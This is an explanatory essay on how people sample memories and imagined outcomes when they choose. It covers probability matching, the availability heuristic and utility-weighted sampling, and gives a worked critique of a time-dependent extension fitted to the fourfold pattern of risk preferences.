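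The best number of samples depends on the penalty for mistakes and on how long acting takes relative to drawing a sample, which is a ratio of ten here. If mistakes carry no penalty, one sample is clearly best at this ratio. One sample beats blind guessing once the ratio passes 3 (Vul and colleagues give the figure as 2, but their formula implies 3), and three samples don't beat one until it reaches 39. If a mistake loses as much as a right answer earns, one sample is always worth taking, and three overtake it at a ratio of 9, so three are slightly better here. Vul and colleagues think ratios near ten are reasonable for laboratory tasks, though they call this speculation.

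The conclusion holds under several changes to the set-up. Someone who stops as soon as her samples agree well enough uses about as many on average as someone who fixes the number beforehand. With as many as 32 options instead of two, one sample is still best over a wide range of assumptions about how long a sample takes. The assumption that p is spread uniformly matters more. If most of her choices had a p of around 0.7, extra samples would be worth more than they are in the table.

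I would put more weight on a different assumption, that time saved on one choice goes into making another. This assumption suits a laboratory or a person shopping for groceries. But people rarely choose a surgeon, and when they do, the few extra minutes spent thinking matter very little compared with the benefit.

### Do people choose this way?

Someone who chooses by one sample will pick each option about as often as it is the right one, a common habit that psychologists call probability matching. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) cites a game by Koehler and James in which people guessed the color of marbles from an urn they knew held 30 green and 10 red. Always guessing green would have been right 75 percent of the time, but most people mixed their guesses in about the same proportions as the marbles, which is right only 62.5 percent of the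 time.

This is weaker support for sampling than it looks. The players already knew the mix, so they had no need to recall or imagine anything, and saying "green" every time is quicker than thinking about it. Gaissmaier and Schooler proposed instead in 2008 that people who match are looking for patterns in the sequence, a habit that helps when patterns exist. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) mentions this explanation and reports matching under every pay scheme tested, although average behaviour lay between pure matching and the best policy.

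Better evidence comes from tasks in which people have to draw on what they know. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the best possible predictions from real baking times. The spread of individual answers closely matched the spread of the probabilities, as if each person had thought of a cake or two and answered from those. In a study of how people learn categories, the group's average also matched an ideal calculation over all possible rules, while most individuals seemed to apply just one or a few.

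Mozer and colleagues objected in 2008 that people might answer like this because each of them knows about only a few cakes. Nobody would then be sampling from a large store of knowledge, and the group would look well informed only because different people know different things. Vul and colleagues reply with studies in which the same person guesses twice. The errors in the two guesses are partly independent and become less alike as more time passes between them, which is hard to explain if the person relies on the same few cakes each time. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle every case. When Vul and colleagues asked people to guess the price of, say, a diamond ring several times, each person's guesses varied much less than real prices do. They acknowledge that they can't tell from those data whether people were reusing the same samples or had mistaken beliefs about prices.

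Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Noise in Cognition*, also argue that variable answers come from sampling. They find that successive errors are correlated over long stretches and that large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts. They propose that the mind moves from one possibility to a nearby one, so its samples are not independent. If they are right, three thoughts contain less information than three independent draws, and extra thinking helps even less than the table suggests.

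People also seem to think harder when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues used people's choices in 25 earlier studies of probability matching to estimate how many samples people were using. This number rose with how much money a person could gain by always choosing the likelier option (the correlation was 0.61, with a 95 percent interval from 0.28 to 0.81). However, the studies differed in many other ways. The estimate also assumes that people were sampling, so the correlation would look the same if higher stakes led people to stop matching for some other reason.

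### Frequencies that people know without recalling cases

People use the availability heuristic only if they judge frequency from the cases that come to mind, and some experiments suggest that they often don't. Choices that look like samples are not enough to show that people are using the heuristic.

Kusev, Ayton and colleagues (2011), in *Judgments Relative to Patterns*, showed 96 students a list of 15 cities and 15 animals, one word at a time. The first run (the first time words of one kind came up in a row) was of cities in some lists and animals in others. Students then estimated the percentage of words that were of one kind, and afterwards wrote down all the words they could remember. They put the category with the first run at about 60 percent, when it was actually 50. But students who saw a run of cities first remembered 52 percent of the cities and 60 percent of the animals, so they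 remembered fewer words from the category they thought was larger. When the first run was of animals, the gap in recall pointed the same way but could have been chance. After randomly ordered lists, the average estimate was 50 percent.

Kusev and colleagues think that people notice which kind of item repeats first and assume it is more common. This takes little effort and is often right, because a run of repeats is more likely to come from the larger category. People showed the same bias with tones, coloured patterns and shapes, and even when the category with the first run made up only 37 percent of the items.

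A defender of availability could answer that people may have formed an impression of the mix while they watched, and so had no reason to search their memories later. Kusev and colleagues say that the students may have judged as they went along. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the heuristic's range, because it implies that people rely on remembered cases only when they have no ready impression. The defender could add that the study's near-zero correlations between recall and estimates are not very informative, because a student with a good memory remembers more of both categories, whichever seemed larger. But this would not explain why the averages moved in opposite directions.

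People can also keep fairly good track of how often something happens without trying. Betsch, Glauer and colleagues (2010), in *Encoding, storage and judgment of experienced frequency and duration*, had 60 students read first names aloud from a screen without telling them they would have to judge frequency. Names that had appeared two, four and eight times got average estimates of about 4.5, 5.9 and 7.9, which are in the right order but show the familiar pull toward the middle. The total time a name had spent on the screen, which ranged from 8 to 24 seconds, made no difference to the estimates. If students had judged by how easily each name came back to them, names shown for longer should have seemed more frequent.

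That result did not hold in two further experiments, where Betsch and colleagues made students attend to the names for longer or used richer material, and exposure time biased the frequency estimates. Their review of earlier work also suggests that exposure time mostly affects estimates of a category's size, such as how many different cities were on a list, and has less effect on estimates of how often a single item appeared. For a single repeated item, a general sense of familiarity may be enough. *Late positive complex in event-related potentials tracks memory signals*, a study of brain recordings, describes familiarity as the main basis of accurate frequency judgments under many laboratory conditions. A category, by contrast, has members that a person can call to mind, such as the divorced couples or the famous names in the 1973 experiment.

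So the two sides may often be describing different tasks. Nobody needs to recall cases to know that E is a common letter, but someone asked how many of her acquaintances have had a particular cancer probably does. In the German study of causes of death, counting remembered cases did best on that sort of question. Vul and colleagues apply their claim only to choices and best guesses. They say that people seem to use many more samples, or the whole distribution, when they give graded judgments such as how likely something is. Their calculation is therefore a better defence of choosing from a few cases than of estimating a frequency from them.

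### When one mistake is much worse than another

The calculation also treats every wrong answer as equally bad. Vul and colleagues illustrate the problem with Russian roulette, where one chamber in six is loaded. A person who imagines a single outcome will fail to imagine the gun firing five times in six, and one who imagines three will still fail to do so 58 percent of the time. The driver at the parking meter had the same problem with lower stakes, since his two memories usually contained no fine.

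Thinking for longer would improve these judgments, but only slowly. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might instead bring high-stakes possibilities to mind more often than their probability warrants, and they note that this would produce some of the known availability effects. They left the idea for future research, and Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu took it up in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*.

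## Why can it pay to think of extreme outcomes more often than they happen?

Someone who imagines only a few outcomes, in proportion to how often they happen, will seldom think of a rare disaster. Lieder and colleagues calculated that an outcome should come to mind in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much is at stake. They call this utility-weighted sampling, and they justify it using a method that statisticians use to estimate averages by simulation.

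Each possible outcome o of an action has a probability p(o) and a value Δu(o), the utility a person gains or loses by acting instead of not acting if o happens. The person should act if the expected utility gain, E[Δu], is above zero. For the driver thinking of skipping the parking meter, E[Δu] is −£1.10.

### Why representative sampling is not enough

Lieder and colleagues use Russian roulette as an example. They value survival at +1, for the thrill and for avoiding ridicule, and death at −1 billion, so the expected value of playing is about −167 million. If a player imagines n outcomes at their true frequencies, the chance that she never imagines the gun firing is (5/6)ⁿ, which is still 16 percent for ten outcomes. She must imagine 51 outcomes to decline the game at least 99.99 percent of the time. At 0.3 seconds per outcome, that takes about 15 seconds, which is probably short enough for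 a decision about risking her life.

Their other example needs far more samples. Suppose that riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth minus one billion, and that no other outcome is worth more than 1 either way. Riding without a helmet then has an expected value of about −1,000, so the rider should wear one. But n representative samples all miss the disaster with probability (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to one half when n reaches about 693,000. At 0.3 seconds per sample, she would have to think for about 58 hours for an even chance of noticing the danger.

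Noticing the danger is also easier than estimating its probability. By a rule of thumb in Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018), the number of samples needed to estimate a rare event's probability to within about 10 percent is 100 divided by that probability, or 100 million here.

A person with time for only a few samples has to leave out nearly everything that could happen. Leaving out an outcome drops its term, p(o) × Δu(o), from the sum that makes up the expected gain. For the helmet, the disaster's term is −1,000, and all the other terms together come to at most 1. Representative sampling almost always drops the disaster's term, which determines the right choice, and keeps some of the others. Lieder and colleagues add that the largest gains and losses in everyday life are often the least likely, so this problem is common beyond firearms and motorcycles.

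### Oversampling and correcting for it

Owen gives the standard remedy, which is to draw more samples from the region that matters and then correct for the distortion. This is importance sampling. Instead of drawing outcomes with their real probabilities p, a person draws them with some other set of probabilities, q. She then gives each one a weight, w = p/q, so that an outcome that comes to mind five times too often counts for a fifth as much. With s samples, her estimate of the expected gain is the weighted average

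(w₁Δu(o₁) + … + wₛΔu(oₛ)) / (w₁ + … + wₛ)

Suppose the driver at the parking meter thinks of fines half the time, although he gets one on only a tenth of his visits. A fine then has a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and a visit without a fine has a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. He again has time to recall two memories.

| What comes to mind | How often | His estimate | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine, twice | 25% | +£1.00 | Skips the meter |
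| One fine, one escape | 50% | −£1.10 | Pays |
| Two fines | 25% | −£20.00 | Pays |

He now makes the right choice on 75 percent of his visits, compared with 19 percent when he remembered fines only as often as they happened. When he remembers one visit with a fine and one without, the weights make his estimate exactly right. Without them, his estimate would be −£9.50.

The correction is incomplete, though. His estimates average −£5.30, a statistical bias of −£4.20, whereas representative sampling had none. The bias arises because he divides by the total weight, a version of the method that statisticians call self-normalised. Dividing by the number of samples instead would remove the bias, but he would then need to know p and q exactly, not just their relative values across outcomes.

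### Which outcomes should come to mind?

Any q that leaves out no possible outcome will give the right answer with enough samples, but some give a better answer than others from only a few. Lieder and colleagues look for the q that minimizes the average squared error of the estimate. They do this because a person chooses wrongly only when her estimate is on the wrong side of zero. The estimate is then off by at least the amount she loses by choosing badly, so keeping the error small also keeps the loss small.

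The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. For the self-normalised estimate, with Σ meaning a sum over all the outcomes, these are approximately

bias ≈ (1/s) × Σ [p(o)²/q(o)] × (E[Δu] − Δu(o))

variance ≈ (1/s) × Σ [p(o)²/q(o)] × (Δu(o) − E[Δu])²

As the number of samples s grows, the bias and the variance both shrink in proportion to 1/s, so the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/s². If the driver who thinks of fines half the time had 100 memories instead of two, the variance would be about 0.14 and the squared bias about 0.0009. With many samples, nearly all the error comes from variance, so Lieder and colleagues minimise the variance and ignore the bias.

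The probabilities in q have to add up to one, so thinking more about one outcome means thinking less about another. Adding a little to q(o) lowers the variance at a rate proportional to

[p(o) × (Δu(o) − E[Δu]) / q(o)]²

If this rate were higher for fines than for escapes, the driver could reduce the variance by thinking of fines a little more and escapes a little less. He can make no further improvement once the rate is the same for every outcome, and this happens when

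q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o) − E[Δu]|

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. An outcome should come to mind in proportion to its probability times its distance from the average.

Llorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, prove the same formula another way and show that the variance of the resulting estimate is the square of the average distance from the mean, divided by s. With representative sampling, the variance is the average *squared* distance, also divided by s, which is larger when some outcomes lie much further from the mean than others. For the parking meter, the two figures before dividing by s are 14.3 and 39.7, so representative sampling needs about 2.8 times as many samples to be equally precise. For the motorcycle, it needs about 250,000 times as many.

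When an action has only two possible outcomes, this formula always gives each of them half the samples, however rare or terrible one of them is. This is because probability times distance from the mean is the same for both outcomes. (Owen sets the proof as an exercise.) So the driver in the table above was already using the best q by this standard, and a Russian roulette player using the formula would think of death half the time.

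### What to do without knowing the average

The formula has an obvious defect, because it includes E[Δu]. Anyone who knew that number would know whether to act and would have no reason to imagine anything. LLorente and Martino suggest replacing it with a running estimate and improving that as samples come in. Lieder and colleagues suggest using the average result of past decisions in similar situations. If a person has no idea whether an action is good or bad, they argue, she has no more reason to expect a positive average than a negative one, so she should start from zero. That gives the usual form of utility-weighted sampling:

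q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o)|

For the parking meter, escaping the fine scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and getting the fine scores 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, so the fine comes to mind 69 percent of the time (2.0/2.9). The roulette player fails to think of death only about five times in a billion, so she needs one sample instead of 51. The motorcyclist thinks of the disaster at least 99.9 percent of the time.

Zero is a better choice than this reasoning makes it sound. For ordinary importance sampling, which is unbiased, both Owen and LLorente and Martino give p(o) × |Δu(o)| as the exact optimum for any number of samples, and this formula doesn't include the unknown average. To turn her samples into an estimate, the person also needs to know the average size of the stakes, but she doesn't need it to make a choice.

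### Counting instead of calculating

Under utility-weighted sampling, w is proportional to 1/|Δu(o)|, so multiplying w by Δu(o) gives, up to a constant factor, +1 if the outcome favours acting and −1 if it favours not acting. The numerator of the weighted average is therefore proportional to the number of imagined outcomes in favour of acting minus the number against. Since the denominator is always positive, the estimate is above zero exactly when most of the imagined outcomes favour acting.

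She can therefore just count how many of the imagined outcomes favor each option. In a talk, Lieder and colleagues illustrate this with someone choosing between a jacket and a shirt. He imagines rain, sunshine and wind, and asks which garment would be better in each case. The jacket is better in two of the three, so he wears it. He can count each case equally, even though getting soaked is worse than being slightly too warm, because the stakes have already affected how often each kind of weather came to mind. If he also allowed for them when adding up, he would be counting them twice.

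A choice between two options depends on the difference between them. In Lieder and colleagues' model, a person imagines pairs of outcomes, one for each option, in proportion to the pair's probability times the size of the difference in utility. Suppose lottery ticket A has a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000 and otherwise loses $1, while ticket B has a 10 percent chance of winning $1,000 and otherwise loses $100. If utility is proportional to money and the draws are independent, the pairs come out as follows.

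| What happens | Probability | A minus B | How often it comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins, B loses | 0.9% | +$1,100 | 5.0% |
| A loses, B wins | 9.9% | −$1,001 | 50.3% |
| Both lose | 89.1% | +$99 | 44.7% |
| Both win | 0.1% | $0 | Never |

She never imagines both tickets winning, because two equally good outcomes cancel out and wouldn't help her choose. The table also shows that ticket B is better by only 99 cents on average, and a single imagined pair of outcomes would lead her to B just over half the time.

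### One thought is right more often than not

In an example from Lieder and colleagues where the difference is larger, a person chooses between a sure $1 and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of winning $99 and a 90 percent chance of losing $1. The gamble is worth $9 on average, so a person who cares only about money should take it. Winning is $98 better than the sure dollar, so it scores 0.1 × 98 = 9.8. Losing is $2 worse, so it scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

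The win comes to mind 84.5 percent of the time (9.8/11.6), although it happens only 10 percent of the time. (The manuscript's main text gives 86 percent, but its appendix has the correct figure.) Someone who imagines a single outcome therefore takes the gamble 84.5 percent of the time. If she sampled outcomes as often as they happen, she would take it 10 percent of the time.

If she imagines two outcomes, both are wins 71.4 percent of the time, one is a win 26.2 percent of the time, and both are losses 2.4 percent of the time. If she tosses a coin when the count is tied, she again takes the gamble 84.5 percent of the time. The second outcome doesn't help someone who only counts wins and losses, because it can tie the count but not reverse it. A third outcome raises the figure to 93.5 percent.

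The same arithmetic works for any action. Let G be its expected gains, meaning each gain times its probability, all added up, and let L be its expected losses, added up in the same way. Under utility-weighted sampling, a single imagined outcome favours acting with probability

G / (G + L)

Acting is the right choice when G is larger than L, which is also when this probability is above one half. So a person who thinks of one outcome and acts only if it is good will be right more often than not, unless G and L are equal, in which case the choice doesn't matter. If one is twice the other, she is right 67 percent of the time, and if one is ten times the other, 91 percent. Her mistakes are most common when G and L are close, which is also when a mistake loses her the least utility. Averaged over the outcomes that might come to mind, she loses at most one eighth of G + L in utility.

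Representative sampling has no such guarantee. A person who imagines one outcome, drawn with its true probability, acts with a probability equal to the chance of a gain, however large the gains and losses are.

This result depends on measuring extremity from zero. If the driver instead measured it from his true average of −£1.10, as the original formula recommends, he would think of a fine half the time. With only one memory, he would then do no better than chance, whereas measuring from zero makes him right 69 percent of the time. Lieder and colleagues adopted zero as an approximation for practical reasons, but it works better than the exact formula for someone who recalls only one outcome.

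### Where the overestimates come from

With enough samples, the weights stop people from believing that fines are as common as their memories suggest. But they can't correct a single sample, because the same weight appears on the top and bottom of the average and cancels. If the driver's only memory is of a fine, counting it for one twentieth as much makes no difference, since he has no other memory to compare it with.

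Suppose he estimates how often he is fined from the same weighted memories. The true figure is 10 percent. If he measures extremity from zero, his answers average 69 percent with one memory, 50 percent with two and 14 percent with ten. With many memories, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to their number, so with 100 he would overestimate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Lieder and colleagues derive a general prediction from the bias formula. The proportion by which someone overestimates an event's frequency should be roughly

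(1/s) × (c − 1/|Δu(o)|)

up to a scaling factor, where c is the same for all the events she is considering. The overestimate grows with extremity but levels off, so an event a thousand times worse than another need not be overestimated a thousand times as much. Events mild enough for the bracket to be negative should be underestimated. Whether people's estimates follow this pattern is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed.

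This differs slightly from the usual account of availability bias because it treats the overestimate as a side effect of judging frequency from a set of memories suited to making choices. The overestimate also depends on using the self-normalised average. A person who somehow knew the average size of the stakes could use the ordinary version instead, and their estimates would be right on average.

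### Does a smaller error mean a better choice?

The derivation assumes that a person who wants to choose well should make her estimates as accurate as possible, but accurate estimates don't always lead to the best choices. Suppose an action almost certainly gains 1 but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 9,000. The expected gain, G, is 0.9999 and the expected loss, L, is 0.9, so she should act, though the margin is small. If she draws one utility-weighted sample, she refuses 47 percent of the time (0.9/1.8999), compared with once in 10,000 times if she draws one representative sample.

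The utility-weighted estimate is nevertheless much better by the standard of squared error. The true gain is about 0.1. If she uses the ordinary version, she estimates it as either +1.9 or −1.9, with a variance of 3.6. With a representative sample, she usually estimates +1 and occasionally −9,000, with a variance of about 8,100. However, the utility-weighted estimate has the wrong sign almost half the time, which almost never happens with a representative sample.

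This does not make representative sampling the better policy, since it leads her to act almost regardless of the danger. If the possible loss were 11,000 instead of 9,000, she should refuse. She would do so 52 percent of the time with one utility-weighted sample, but hardly ever with a representative one. If the loss were a million, she would lose about 99 per decision on average with representative sampling and about 1 with utility-weighted sampling. Someone who samples by utility does slightly worse in close cases but is much less likely to face ruin in lopsided ones.

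Abbasnejad, Domke and Sanner (2015), in *Loss-Calibrated Monte Carlo Action Selection*, arrived at the same sampling rule for two options while studying decisions by machines, and they are more explicit about this gap. They began with the utility lost through choosing badly, which with two options is exactly proportional to the chance of a wrong choice. They could not minimise this chance directly, so they minimised an upper limit on it that depends on the variance. Reducing that limit generally makes mistakes less likely, but not always.

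Their simulated tasks included deciding whether to leave a generator running when its temperature was uncertain, and steering a robot that had confused two ends of a room and might fall down the stairs. Utility-weighted sampling needed only a small fraction of the samples to find the better action as reliably as representative sampling did. When the generator task involved temperatures at 100 points and only 200 samples, representative sampling never found the better action, while utility-weighted sampling sometimes did. They designed these problems to have narrow regions where the choice mattered a great deal, so the results don't show how common such problems are.

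A second difficulty is that Lieder and colleagues' theory is about people who draw few samples, but they ignore the bias because it matters little when the number of samples, s, is large. Their own fits to people's choices and memories give between one and ten samples. With one self-normalised sample, the estimate is the value of whatever came to mind. A Russian roulette player who thinks of death estimates −1 billion, which is wrong by 833 million. If she thinks of survival, she estimates +1, which is wrong by only 167 million. Never thinking of death would therefore minimise her squared error with one sample, and she would then play every time.

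Utility-weighted sampling saves her life here, even though its squared error is five times that of representative sampling. So the argument from variance can't justify it for someone who draws a single sample. The better justification is that G/(G + L) is above one half exactly when she should act. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, Nobandegani and colleagues have since derived a formula that accounts for the number of samples and approaches the formula above as that number grows.

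### How a mind could sample this way

The rule seems to require a person to know how extreme an outcome is before she has thought of it. Replacing the average with zero doesn't help, since she still needs |Δu(o)| for every outcome to decide which ones to imagine. Llorente and Martino describe a similar problem for computers, which usually have difficulty sampling from the best q. Abbasnejad and colleagues had to use a slow method that moves from one possible state to the next, so each of their samples took more computation than an ordinary one.

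Lieder and colleagues reply that the bias toward extreme outcomes arises earlier, when a person forms the memory. On their account, an experience leaves a trace whose strength is proportional to how far the outcome was from what she expected. Later she recalls outcomes in proportion to the strength of their traces, so she doesn't need to inspect them first. She can work out the weight for a memory after recalling it, because by then she knows how extreme the outcome was.

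They turn this into a learning rule for the link between an action and each of its outcomes. Let r be the value of what just happened and r̄ the value she expected, so that |r − r̄| is the size of the surprise. If the outcome has just followed the action,

new strength = (1 − γ) × (old strength + α × |r − r̄|)

where α sets how fast she learns and γ how fast she forgets. The links to outcomes that did not happen this time only fade, by the same factor of 1 − γ. The expectation r̄ then moves a little toward r. When she next considers the action, each outcome comes to mind with a probability equal to its share of the total strength.

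Each time an outcome occurs, its link strengthens in proportion to its extremity, so in the long run the link's strength is proportional to the outcome's probability times its extremity. For example, suppose the driver skips the meter 100 times, forgets nothing and always expects zero. His 90 escapes add 90 × 1 = 90 units of strength, and his 10 fines add 10 × 20 = 200. A fine then comes to mind 200/290, or 69 percent, of the time, as the theory requires, without his having to calculate a probability.

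How often the driver remembers fines depends on the reward he expects, r̄, which the model defines as a running average of all recent rewards, whatever action led to them. If parking is a small part of his life and his other rewards average about zero, fines make up 69 percent of his memories. If all his rewards came from skipping meters, his expectation would settle near −£1.10, and fines would make up half his memories.

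Lieder and colleagues' example of a gambler is close to this second case. She has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once. If she expects her average result, a loss of about 26 cents, she will recall the single win as often as all the losses combined. Although she is $345 down overall, the first outcome she recalls will encourage her to continue half the time.

Lieder and colleagues link the rule to dopamine neurons in the midbrain, whose activity tracks the difference between expected and actual rewards, and to experiments in which people remembered better when the reward was larger. They present it as a proof of principle and expect to revise the details. Still, the rule answers the objection that sampling this way requires knowing the result in advance, at least for outcomes a person has already experienced in similar circumstances.

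The trace strengths need to be about right, because importance sampling with a badly chosen q can be worse than none. In Owen's example, a software project with ten tasks takes 18 days on average, and the aim is to estimate the chance that it takes more than 70. Representative simulation produced such a delay only twice in 10,000 runs. When every task was made four times longer to produce more delays, one run carried 43 percent of the total weight, and the 10,000 runs were worth about five. Lengthening only the four tasks that determined the finishing date worked very well. Statisticians guard against a bad q by drawing a fixed share of the samples, perhaps a tenth, at their true frequencies. A person whose memory mixed in some ordinary days would have similar protection.

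Another difficulty is that a memory trace has one strength, while the importance of an outcome depends on the choice at hand. Someone who was once caught in a terrible storm will remember it easily, which is useful when she is choosing between a jacket and a shirt. But if she is choosing between two shirts that would both be soaked, then under the pairwise rule she should never think of the storm. The learning rule can't produce this, because when she formed the memory she could not know what she would later be choosing between. For gambles described on paper, Lieder and colleagues call it "conceivable" that large differences between payoffs might attract attention and so have the same effect.

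The learning rule also can't be applied to an outcome a person has never experienced. Nobody remembers dying at Russian roulette, and hardly anyone remembers a one-in-a-million crash. People's thoughts of those disasters must come from imagination or other people's accounts, and the rule doesn't specify how strongly a disaster known only in those ways should register.

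## Should the bias depend on how much time there is to think?

Under utility-weighted sampling, the same outcomes should come to mind whether someone has a second to decide or an hour. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* (2018), Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira, Otto and Shultz object that this method is optimal only when the number of samples, s, is large, so they looked for a formula that depends on s.

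### Adding the number of samples

Let d be the distance between an outcome's utility and the expected utility. The earlier optimum was p(o) × d. The new one is

q(o) ∝ p(o) × d × √(1 + 1/(d√s))

The square root is always above 1 and is largest for outcomes close to the average. With one sample, it is 10 when d is 0.01, 1.41 when d is 1 and 1.005 when d is 100. Extreme outcomes are still sampled far more often than their frequency warrants, but outcomes close to the average get a larger share of the samples than under the earlier formula. As s grows, the square root approaches 1 for every outcome, so the new formula approaches the earlier one.

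Both groups simplify by measuring extremity from zero. The driver at the parking meter then thinks of a fine 69 percent of the time under the earlier formula. Under the new one, he does so 62 percent of the time if he expects to recall one memory, 63 percent if he expects two and 68 percent if he expects a hundred. So a person in a hurry should be slightly less preoccupied with fines than a person with time to spare.

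### Is the new formula optimal?

Nobandegani and colleagues describe their formula as rational for both small and large numbers of samples, but the derivation in the appendix doesn't support this.

It starts from the approximate bias and variance that Lieder and colleagues used. Write A for the sum of [p(o)²/q(o)] × d² over all outcomes, and C for the sum of [p(o)²/q(o)] × d. The average squared error is then at most about A/s + C²/s². Nobandegani and colleagues do not minimise the error, or even this expression. They minimise

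A/√s + C/s

because the square of this quantity is at least as large as the approximate error, as long as A is 1 or more. The algebra from there to the formula is correct. But the q that gives the lowest ceiling on the error need not give the lowest error, and the ceiling here can be very high. For a driver who thinks of fines half the time and recalls two memories, the approximate error is 9.4 and the ceiling is 144.

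His true squared error is 90, which differs from both of these values. It follows directly from the three estimates he could make (+£1.00, −£1.10 and −£20.00). The approximation from the new derivation is almost ten times too small because it, too, is accurate only for large samples, which is the limitation the derivation was meant to fix.

With one sample, squared error is smallest for someone who never thinks of the disaster, as with Russian roulette. The driver's squared error is smallest, at 4.4, if he always remembers escapes. The new formula gives him an error of 166 if he measures extremity from his true average, so it isn't optimal by that standard.

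The units are also a problem. A is in squared utility and C is in utility, so adding them is like adding an area to a length. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by 100 changes none of the choices that expected utility theory recommends, but it does change the new formula's result. Here is how often the same driver, recalling one memory of the same car park, should think of a fine.

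| Unit of utility | Earlier formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| One penny | 69% | 69% |
| One pound | 69% | 62% |
| A hundred pounds | 69% | 35% |

Because d and √s appear only as a product, switching from pounds to pence has the same effect as expecting 10,000 times as many samples. Whether A meets the condition of being at least 1 also depends on the unit. For the driver who thinks of fines half the time, A is 14 in pounds and 0.0014 in hundreds of pounds.

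This also affects choices. Under the earlier formula, a person who thinks of one outcome chooses correctly more often than not. The new formula doesn't guarantee this. If the amounts are measured in hundreds of pounds, the driver would wrongly skip the meter 65 percent of the time. But the new formula sometimes does better. The action that almost always gains 1 but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 9,000 is narrowly worth taking, and one sample leads to that choice 61 percent of the time under the new formula, with the unit as given, compared with 53 percent under the old one.

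The objection to Lieder and colleagues stands, but the replacement is better read as a guess about how thoughts might shift under time pressure than as a proof of how they should. One could fix the unit, perhaps by measuring each outcome relative to the range of available outcomes, and test whether the formula then fits what people do.

### Two thoughts that disagree

Nobandegani and colleagues test their formula on the *fourfold pattern* of risk preferences, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1992. People tend to gamble on unlikely gains, as when they buy lottery tickets, and to pay to avoid unlikely losses, as when they buy insurance. These preferences reverse when the outcomes are likely. People then tend to take a sure gain over a larger probable one, but gamble to avoid a probable loss.

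The simulations used two samples and took their utilities from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In the simulations, a gain of x dollars was worth x^0.85 and a loss of x dollars was worth −x^0.95. With these settings, the new formula reproduced the pattern and the earlier one did not. For stakes of $100, with the dollar as the unit of money, the new formula gives these chances of taking the gamble over a sure amount equal to its average value.

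| Gamble | One sample | Two samples | Three samples | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $100 | 39% | 63% | 35% | 0% |
| 90% chance of winning $100 | 48% | 23% | 46% | 0% |
| 10% chance of losing $100 | 54% | 29% | 56% | 100% |
| 90% chance of losing $100 | 50% | 75% | 51% | 100% |

The fourfold pattern appears with two samples and disappears with three. With two samples, it comes from cases where the two imagined outcomes differ. Suppose someone considering a 10 percent chance of $100 imagines winning once and losing once. Under the earlier formula, the two thoughts cancel exactly. Under the new one, the more extreme outcome has slightly more influence. When a prize is unlikely, winning is the more extreme outcome, so she gambles. When a prize is likely, missing it is more extreme, so she takes the sure amount. With three samples, she usually imagines one outcome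 more often than the other, and that outcome determines her choice.

The margin in her case is tiny. Her estimate favours the gamble by 0.24, on a scale where the prize is worth 50.

This also explains the model's claimed robustness to wrong expectations about how many samples a person will draw. In *On Robustness*, Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues simulated people who drew two samples after expecting to draw one, two or 100 million. The fourfold pattern appeared in all three cases. They argue that accounts of rationality should include insensitivity to such mistakes, alongside optimality and the economical use of resources.

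But someone who expects 100 million samples is using almost exactly the earlier formula, which fails with two samples. The only difference is that the earlier formula produces an exact tie, while the new one favours the gamble by about 0.00004. Any noise in a person's sense of what $100 is worth would outweigh that difference. The simulations are robust because they need only a rule that breaks ties in favour of the extreme outcome, and almost any version of the formula provides one.

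Preferences also reverse with the size of the stakes. Most people would rather have a sure $1 million than a 10 percent chance of $10 million, but they tend to prefer the gamble when the amounts are small. For losses, the pattern is the opposite. Nobandegani and colleagues reproduce this as well, using two samples and a logarithmic utility curve that Scholten and Read had fitted to earlier data. The reversal comes from the same tie-breaking. When the chance of winning is 10 percent, the curve makes winning the more extreme outcome for prizes up to $2,500 and not winning the more extreme outcome for larger prizes.

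Nobandegani and colleagues predict that people who draw one sample and people who draw a great many will choose in qualitatively similar ways. They call this prediction counterintuitive and suggest it as a reason to avoid overthinking. In the table above, the first and last columns do mostly lean the same way, toward sure gains and risky losses. But one sample gives only a weak preference (and none for a likely loss), while unlimited samples make the choice certain.

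### Other puzzles

The group has since applied the model to several other puzzles about choice. One is the *decoy effect*, in which adding a clearly worse third option makes people favour the option it most resembles. Another is the St. Petersburg paradox, about a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize starts at $1 and doubles with each tail. The average prize is infinite, yet people offer only a few dollars to play.

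Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, reproduce several findings about these offers, including that capping the number of tosses barely changes what people will pay and that offers rise linearly with the smallest prize. But their simulations assume one sample instead of two, and much flatter utilities, with exponents of 0.35 for gains and 0.45 for losses. A $100 gain is then worth 5 units, compared with 50 under the earlier exponent. Changing both settings from one puzzle to the next gives the model a good deal of freedom to fit the data.

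The group also argues that availability bias can produce the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about a politically active woman named Linda and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo* (Nobandegani, Campoli and Shultz, 2018) defines availability bias as judging an event's probability in proportion to p(o) × |u(o)|. The group reasons that if two events together are much more extreme than either alone, the combination will seem more probable.

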